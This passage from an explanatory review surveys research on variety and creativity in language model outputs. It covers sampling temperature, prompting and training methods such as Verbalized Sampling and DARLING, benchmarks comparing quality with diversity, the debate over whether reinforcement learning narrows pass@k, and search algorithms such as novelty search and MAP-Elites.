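Raising the temperature can reverse this narrowing, but it would also undo useful training. Raising probabilities to the power 3 is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/3, so in the example with three metaphors, a temperature of 3 would turn 78%, 17% and 5% back into 50%, 30% and 20%. If training had made a wrong answer 1,000 times less likely than a good one, the same temperature would leave it only ten times less likely. Software also applies the temperature to each token instead of to whole answers, so a long text has many chances to go wrong.

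Raising the temperature may not produce much variety. In *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models*, Wong (2026) asked GPT-4o to name one of the Great Lakes 100 times at each of several temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, it named Lake Huron once and never named Lake Ontario.

Most of the strongest commercial models don't let developers adjust the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from their requests unless they turn reasoning off, which some of the smaller GPT-6 models allow but GPT-6 Astra doesn't. The Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5.1* says that the temperature must be 1 or left unset. Anthropic's guide to the earlier Claude Fable 5 says that the model keeps Claude Opus 5's restrictions on sampling settings. OpenAI also warns that Astra may repeat phrases across sessions, and recommends specifying a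 writing style.

### Asking for several answers at once

A model asked for one joke at a time is likely to give its most probable joke every time. If it is asked for five at once, the most likely answer is a list of five different jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* also asks the model to state a probability for each answer. The idea is that the most likely response to this request resembles the range of answers the base model would have given.

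The researchers collected 30 answers per prompt, in batches of five where the method allowed it. Their variety score is 100 times the average embedding distance, averaged here over several models from 2024 and 2025:

| Task | One answer at a time | Five in a plain list | Five with probabilities | Reasoning first, then five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
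| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list. Between the first and third columns of scores, the plain list accounts for 89% of the improvement for jokes, 66% for poems and 59% for stories. Human raters saw the same pattern in jokes, where adding probabilities raised their average rating of variety only from 2.93 to 3.01 out of 4. For poems, the rating rose from 2.07 to 2.39.

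*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them within 100 answers when simply asked for all of them, and 77.6% when given the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Much of this gap seems to come from differences between the prompts other than the request for probabilities. Adding probabilities to the plain request lowered its coverage to 87.2%, but removing them from the Verbalized Sampling prompt made almost no difference.

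The effect on quality depends on the model's size and whether it reasons first. When models gave probabilities without reasoning first, an AI judge's scores fell by 4.3 points for smaller models and 2.7 for larger ones. When they reasoned first, scores were almost unchanged for smaller models and rose by 1.6 points for larger ones. Users can also ask for answers with probabilities below some threshold, such as 0.01, and in tests variety increased as the threshold fell. This works even though nobody should take the stated probabilities literally.

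*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gave five models prompts based on methods that designers use to get past obvious ideas. In one, the model had to list ideas, sort them into categories, and then think of ideas outside those categories. Simple prompts of this sort made the ideas more original, but different models' ideas still resembled each other. If everyone uses the same prompt, the models may all shift to a similar new set of ideas.

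### Adding randomness from outside the model

A program can make a random choice itself and give the model the result, instead of asking the model to be less predictable. Wong's method, SimpleStrat, first asks the model for ways to divide up the possible answers, such as US states east and west of the Mississippi. It then picks a group at random and asks for an answer from that group. On story outlines, GPT-4o with this method was as varied at a temperature of 0 as it normally was at 1. On factual questions, it lowered precision, the share of answers that were right, by about 10%.

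Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, changed the language in which a model reasons. They started the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into one of 14 languages other than English, then made it answer in English. They tested four open models on the 100 handwritten NoveltyBench requests, taking 15 answers to each. The share of distinct answers rose by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points on average. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 28.6% (about 4.3 of the 15 answers) to 36.0% (5.4).

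Languages whose internal representations were further from English gave larger gains, and mixing languages helped more than using one. Average quality fell by one to two points out of 100, though it fell further for some combinations. When one model reasoned in Hebrew, its share of distinct answers rose from 38% to 50%, but its quality fell from 96 to 89. The method also requires control over the first words of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that requests that supply the beginning of the model's answer return an error, so users of those models can't apply the method in this form.

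Someone looking for a research topic or a wedding dress often doesn't know what they want until they have seen many options, so five or fifteen answers may be far too few. In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues present a method for such long searches. A program adds a random common noun to the start of the request and begins each new sentence of the answer with the first three letters of a random word. If the request is for a topic in world history, the noun is "food" and the letters are "Pas", the model might produce "Pasta and the silk road".

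They asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields in world history, 1,000 times. The ordinary method produced only 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America, while their method produced 1,307 from around the world. The share of relevant answers fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. The random noun works rather like the nouns people had to include in rhymes in Haught-Tromp's experiments, by making the most familiar answer harder to use.

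The gain is very large, but the test conditions favor the method. A thousand identical requests are the worst case for a repetitive model, and a single request for a long list would presumably have produced more than 19 battlefields. The answers were also judged on relevance, which is a low standard when the request was for interesting battlefields. The method needs a second pass to repair the grammar, which doubles the number of tokens. Luo and colleagues chose not to correct facts in the same pass because the model tended to turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. Users therefore have to check the facts themselves.

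We know less about whether readers notice such changes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compares ways to stop models from reusing the same character names. In blind tests, readers showed no significant preference for the original stories over those that used the paper's main method, but the tests were small. In the least favorable result, readers found the original story more creative in 7 of the 10 comparisons with a clear winner, which could be chance or a real drawback of the method.

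### Training for variety

Developers can also change the model itself. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) tried to combine a base model's variety with an assistant's reliability. They used an existing method to generate 12,000 texts with both models, one token at a time. The assistant supplied punctuation and the tokens that were easy to predict, and the base model took over where many continuations were plausible. The researchers then marked the beginning and end of each passage from the base model and trained the assistant further on these texts. The trained assistant inserts the markers itself and writes more freely between them, so users no longer need the base model.

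In the table below, variety is the average embedding distance between stories. An AI judge scored relevance from 1 to 5, and a model trained on human preferences scored writing quality from 1 to 10.

| Model | Variety | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.309 → 0.458 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 → 0.395 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.250 → 0.295 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
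| Qwen3 8B | 0.399 → 0.369 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.253 → 0.301 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Variety and writing quality each rose for four of the five models, and people judged the new stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons. But relevance to the prompt fell for every model. Stories that stray from the prompt will differ more from each other, so this may account for some of the extra variety.

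The most direct approach is to reward variety during training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called DARLING, in which the model generates several answers to each request. A classifier identifies which answers express the same idea, and DARLING multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it.

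Suppose the model writes four metaphors. Two are about rivers and have a quality of 0.9 each, while one about a thief and one about a loom have a quality of 0.8 each. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the average reward is 0.85, so the river metaphors are above average and become more likely. In DARLING, each river metaphor differs from only two of the other three answers, which reduces its reward to 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The thief and loom metaphors differ from all the others, so their rewards stay at 0.8. The average is now 0.7, so the thief and loom metaphors become more likely and the river metaphors less likely. Because DARLING multiplies quality by distinctness, a unique but worthless answer still gets a reward of zero.

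Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from real users and counted distinct answers with NoveltyBench. The second measure is how often an AI judge preferred a model's answers to a standard set:

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Wins against standard answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B at the start | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 48.7% |
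| After DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B at the start | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| After DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Ordinary training improved quality but reduced variety, as we would expect from the formula for preference training. DARLING improved both. Before DARLING, the larger model answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet. Afterwards, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

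The variety scores may be somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier. The model may partly have learned what this kind of classifier counts as different. The quality scores don't have this problem, because they come from other AI judges. Li and colleagues think quality rose because a model that keeps trying different answers during training has more chances to find good ones.

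## Whether the two abilities rise and fall together

Ordinary reinforcement learning made a Llama model's answers better but less varied, while DARLING improved both. Training can therefore move quality and variety in opposite directions or together. Several groups have scored the same models on both to find out what usually happens as models improve. Nearly all of those models date from 2023 to 2025.

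### Better solutions, similar variety

Tan and colleagues gave 14 models the practical puzzles from the MacGyver dataset. They measured the semantic entropy of ten possible next steps at each point in a solution, and AI judges scored the finished solution for feasibility, safety and effectiveness. The average of those three scores is the task fulfilment below:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Task fulfilment |
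|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 2.19 | 0.22 |
| Vicuna 33B | 2.17 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.13 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.08 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.02 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 2.08 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 32B without reasoning | 2.08 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 2.02 | 0.52 |

Larger and newer models solved the puzzles better, but their entropy hardly changed. Tan and colleagues suggest that current training rewards correct solutions without widening the range of ideas a model considers.

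The measure also had little room to rise. Ten equally likely steps that all differ in meaning have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30, and GPT-4o's 2.08 is already equivalent to eight equally common ideas. The entropy could have fallen a long way but didn't, so the result is better evidence that improvement preserved variety than that it failed to add any. The result also covers only single steps, and a model that considers eight different next steps might still produce similar complete solutions.

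The pattern changed on the other two tasks, which were tested with only four models each. Qwen3 without reasoning did better than GPT-4o on research ideas (0.51 against 0.35) with lower entropy (1.66 against 2.07). On stories, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest entropy and the worst task fulfilment. For every model, the two scores correlated weakly across individual problems. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that developers could improve either one separately.

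### Small models and useful molecules

In the molecule experiments by Tao and colleagues, the two abilities clearly conflicted. For requests about general chemical properties and drug absorption, the share of molecules that met the request correlated negatively with structural diversity (−0.72) and with the share of non-duplicates (−0.81). The 70-billion-parameter Llama models met more requests than the 8-billion-parameter ones but produced more duplicates.

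The small models' variety might have come from useless molecules. To check, the researchers counted only those that met the request, were absent from the reference data and didn't duplicate another molecule in the batch:

| Model family | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 55.6% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.4% | 12.6% |

The small models produced about three times as many useful, distinct molecules as the large ones. A chemist who wants one molecule would still do better with a large model, but a small model is better for producing hundreds of candidates for the laboratory. The gap probably depends on batch size, since a repetitive model produces more duplicates the longer it runs.

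Giving a model examples had a similar effect. When GPT-3.5 had to design molecules that bind to a protein called GSK3β, it succeeded 3.2% of the time without examples and 69.8% with ten. The share of its molecules that weren't duplicates fell from 96.5% to 40.6%. But the examples helped overall, because the share that were successful, new and distinct rose from 3.2% to 11.2%.

When Llama 3 8B had to produce molecules that are easy to make, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 increased diversity without reducing success. The success rate fell only above 1. These models are all old, the newest being DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024, so a 2026 model may not have the same trade-off.

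### Seventeen models on eight tests

*CreativityPrism* combines eight existing tests, including NeoCoder, the Divergent Association Task and several kinds of creative writing. It sorts their scores into quality, novelty (how far an answer departs from familiar ones) and diversity. The 17 models came out between December 2023 and April 2025. Their average scores have these correlations:

| Scores compared | All 17 models | The ten smaller open models |
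|---|---|---|
| Quality and novelty | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Quality and diversity | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Novelty and diversity | 0.78 | −0.07 |

Across all the models, quality, novelty and diversity seem to rise together, mostly because the seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did better on nearly everything than the ten that researchers can run on their own computers. Among those ten, quality is only weakly related to novelty or diversity, though ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

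The individual measures agree even less. Pairs of measures from the same domain, such as creative writing, had an average correlation of 0.49, and pairs from different domains averaged 0.34. Two measures of novelty, one for surprising turns in stories and one for new programming techniques, had a correlation of −0.25. *CreativityPrism* attributes this to the novelty scores comparing answers with different things, such as web text, known solutions or common associations.

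Another problem is that the diversity scores measure variety only within a single answer: the distance between words in one list, the range of ideas in one response, or the wording and perspectives of one story. A model could therefore score well by giving the same varied answer every time it gets the same request, like the models that always named "quasar" or "justice".

NeoCoder shows the sharpest apparent conflict between the two abilities. When five techniques were banned, 14 of the 17 models wrote no correct program that obeyed the bans, and the other three succeeded about 1% of the time. Yet ten models scored above 0.98 for using techniques absent from human solutions. Broken programs can also score highly on this measure, so these scores don't necessarily show originality. GPT-4 scored only 0.15 in the original experiment, so the two experiments' scores may not measure quite the same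 thing.

### Changing one and watching the other

Models differ in size, data and training all at once, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, instead changed how the same models produced their answers. They used three methods meant to reduce false statements:

- In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.
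- DoLa compares the predictions of a late layer of the network with those of an earlier one, and favors tokens that gained probability in between.
- Retrieval gives the model relevant documents to read before it answers.

The researchers had expected Chain of Verification, DoLa and retrieval to suppress creativity. On NeoCoder and the CS4 story test, Chain of Verification usually raised the divergent scores, mostly by 2% to 8%. DoLa usually lowered them by 1% to 3%, and by about 8% for the smallest model's stories. Retrieval, which they tried only on NeoCoder's programming problems, had no consistent effect. The convergent scores stayed roughly the same with all three methods.

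This is more direct evidence that one ability can change without the other, but the changes are small and the measures are weak. NeoCoder's divergent score has the problem with broken programs. The score for stories counts repeated runs of words, so a story could score higher with new phrasing but no new idea.

### Novelty against usefulness

In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) built an artificial world in which they could calculate both novelty and usefulness exactly. The world is a network in which points stand for concepts and the letters on the links between them stand for kinds of relation. The researchers trained small language models on individual links, then asked the models for a path between two distant points that used certain letters and avoided others.

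A path is more novel if it is longer and uses rarer letters:

novelty = a × (number of steps) + b × (average of −ln w)

Here w is how common each letter is, and the researchers choose the weights a and b. A path with three steps whose letters have frequencies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has an average surprise of about 1.39, so with both weights set to 1 its novelty is 4.39. A path's usefulness is zero if it breaks any rule, and otherwise increases with the number of rules. The creativity score is novelty multiplied by usefulness.

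As the researchers added rules, the paths became less novel. This happened in models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters, and the decline was no smaller in the larger models.

One reason to expect such a trade-off is that every extra step is another chance to use a forbidden letter or a link that doesn't exist. If each step has a 90% chance of being acceptable, a path of three steps succeeds 73% of the time and a path of ten steps only 35%. The paths that succeed will therefore tend to be short, even if the model has no preference for familiar ideas.

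Schapiro and colleagues also report that models fail at harder tasks mainly because they violate the constraints, rather than because their paths lack novelty. Their error analysis supports only part of this claim. Most of the failed paths contained invented points or links, though these errors became much rarer at 100 million parameters, where paths that were invalid for other reasons were nearly as common. But an unoriginal path that obeys the rules gets a low score and doesn't count as a failure, so the analysis can't show whether constraint violations are a bigger problem than lack of novelty.

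They connect the trade-off to earlier findings that AI-generated research ideas look novel but often turn out to be impractical, and they doubt the long-term creative potential of current language models. Results from models with at most 100 million parameters are weak support for such a broad conclusion. In 2026 an AI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a code that an expert found bizarre, and a proof has to meet about as strict a condition as there is. Larger models may still face the trade-off, but they have still found answers that are both unfamiliar and correct.

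### Why a search needs different attempts

A search needs only one good answer. Two AI models found essentially the same counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and mathematicians would have gained little from a different one. But the attempts leading to an answer have to differ, because repeating a failed attempt won't make it succeed.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, makes this visible when researchers average it over all the problems in a test. Suppose that one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance on every problem:

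| Attempts per problem | Always solves half | 10% chance on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 50% | 47% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% |
| 10 | 50% | 65% |
| 100 | 50% | 99.997% |

On a single attempt, the first model is five times as likely to answer correctly. From the seventh attempt on, the second model is ahead, provided that a verifier can pick out the right answers. Without a verifier, the user is left with a hundred answers to each problem, about ninety of them wrong.

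In practice nobody knows a model's exact chance of solving a problem on one try. Researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If two of ten attempts are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

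To score high on pass@k at large k, a model must keep some probability on a correct answer to each problem, including the problems where its most likely approach fails. Variety raises the score only when it produces correct answers.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards a model for correct answers, and it clearly raises the chance of success on a single try. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training also reduces the number of problems the model can solve when given many tries.

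In theory, preference training need not lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Under the formula for this training, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ideal training multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every problem. If the factor is 100, a 0.1% chance becomes about 9%. Pass@k then rises for every k, except on problems where the chance was exactly zero, where it remains zero.

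Real training can make a model's outputs less varied because what it learns on one problem affects how it approaches others. Suppose a model can use algebra or draw a diagram, and chooses each half the time. Algebra works on 70% of the problems and a diagram on the other 30%, but the model can't tell which is which. It solves 50% of the problems on one try and 99.9% in ten. Since algebra earns more rewards, training may teach the model to use it every time. The model would then solve 70% of the problems however many tries it gets, which is better than before on one try but worse in ten.

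Yang Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave mathematics, programming and visual problems to base models and to versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when allowed one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

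Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected later that year that a base model can get a right answer by luck. Answers in the American AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted a solution only if an AI judge also accepted its reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems however many attempts they had. This weakens the case that training causes narrowing in mathematics. The objection is weaker in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

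Nvidia's ProRL, also from 2025, trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of problem, with safeguards to stop its answers from becoming too uniform. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the base model failed to solve in every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the base model was already strong, the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems.

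Even this doesn't prove that training created a new ability, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. But for someone who can only make a limited number of attempts, raising the chance of success from one in a billion to one in ten is practically the same as creating a new ability.

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Short training on a narrow set of problems can concentrate a model on the methods that succeed most often, while longer and broader training can extend the range of problems it solves in practice. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always make answers uniform. The OLMo model trained without the earlier stages of post-training kept nearly all its variety, and DARLING improved both pass@1 and pass@k on competition mathematics.

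### Keeping candidates that look worse

Long before language models, researchers ran into the same problem in evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes small changes to the best candidates. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley illustrated it with a robot in a maze. If the program rewards the robot for ending up close to the exit, the robot may drive into a dead end right beside the exit and stay there. Every route out first leads away from the exit, so the robot's score has to drop before it can improve.

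Their solution was novelty search, which ignores the goal while it chooses candidates:

1. Create a set of random robot controllers and run each one in the maze.
2. Record where each robot ends up.
3. Score each robot by its average distance from the most similar end points, both in the current set and in an archive of earlier ones.
4. Add some of the most unusual end points to the archive.
5. Make small changes to the controllers with the highest novelty scores, and repeat until one happens to reach the exit.

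Novelty search soon stops rewarding robots for reaching a dead end where many have already been, so the search moves on to new places. In a hard maze that Lehman and Stanley described in 2011, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3.

The method works well when a candidate can do only a limited number of different things. In an open field without walls, a robot could keep finding new places forever without approaching the exit. Most books in Borges's library are new too, so novelty alone wouldn't help anyone find a good one.

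MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, uses both novelty and quality. Applied to the ten-condition poem, it would work like this:

1. Choose features in which the poems should differ, such as the rhyme sound and the subject, and make a grid with a cell for each combination.
2. Write some poems, count how many of the ten conditions each one meets, and put it in its cell.
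3. Pick a poem at random from the grid and change it a little.
4. Count the conditions that the new poem meets, and find its cell, which may differ from the old poem's.
5. If that cell is empty, or holds a poem that meets fewer conditions, put the new poem there. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat from the third step.

An ordinary search might keep only poems that meet nine conditions, all with the same rhyme, even if that rhyme makes the tenth condition impossible to meet. MAP-Elites also keeps a poem that meets only six conditions but uses a different rhyme, because it is the best in its cell, and that poem may lead to a solution.

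The algorithm supports both kinds of creativity because it returns a grid of different poems, each the best of its kind found so far. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the features. Ten features with ten values each would need ten billion cells, and a badly chosen pair might separate poems in ways that don't help the search. AlphaEvolve's method for deciding which programs to keep is partly based on MAP-Elites. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to stories and poems, using language models to write the variations, sort them and judge their quality.

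### Planning an original answer

These algorithms add variety from outside the model. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, argue that the usual way of training a language model makes it harder for the model to produce varied and original answers by itself. They tested this on four artificial tasks:

| Task | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two points that share a parent in a hidden network, followed by the parent |
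| Triangle discovery | Three points in a hidden network that are all linked to each other |
| Circle construction | A jumbled list of links that form one closed loop |
| Line construction | A jumbled list of links that form one unbroken line |

Sibling discovery is a simplified version of writing a pun. A joke about the shoes that spies wear ends with "sneakers", but the writer has to think of that word before choosing spies and shoes. In the construction tasks, an answer counts as new only if it jumbles the links in a new pattern, so renaming the points isn't enough.

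The score is the share of outputs that are correct, not in the training data, and different from each other. If 20 of 100 outputs are incorrect, 50 are copies of training examples, and 10 of the other 30 are repeats, the score is 20%.

In ordinary training, the model is given the correct beginning of each example and learns to predict the next token. This makes the parent in sibling discovery very easy to predict, because it is the only point linked to both of the children that come before it. Training therefore doesn't teach the model to choose the parent first. The model has to learn which children go together instead, which takes far more data. With 10 parents that have 100 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but about 99,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

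Nagarajan and colleagues compared this with training in which the model also has to predict all the tokens of an answer at once, without seeing the correct beginning. The change in training raised the score of a two-billion-parameter model about fivefold on the two discovery tasks. A small diffusion model, which starts from a blank sequence and fills it in over several rounds, also scored up to five times as high as a similar-sized model with ordinary training. The models with ordinary training lost most of their points because they copied the training data.

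The argument doesn't show that next-token training makes originality impossible. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data, and very small models of the usual type gained little or nothing from predicting all the tokens at once. A model that reasons before it answers could write down "sneakers" first and build the joke afterwards. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test this, and they doubt that writing out ideas one after another efficiently explores a very large space.

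Their other proposal, seed-conditioning, changes where the randomness comes from. During training, they put a meaningless random string in front of every example. To get an answer, they give the model a new random string and take the most probable token at each step. The answers still vary, because each string leads the model to a different one. On these tasks the method did at least as well as raising the temperature, and longer strings usually helped more.

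It isn't clear why strings with no connection to the examples help. The string may commit the model to a single plan from the start, while temperature makes it choose each token from a mixture of many plans. In two of the tests with a small model, the advantage depended on a common setting that limits each choice to the 50 most probable tokens. Seed-conditioning requires special training, while Luo and colleagues' random nouns work with an existing model. Nobody knows yet whether seed-conditioning would produce better jokes or metaphors.
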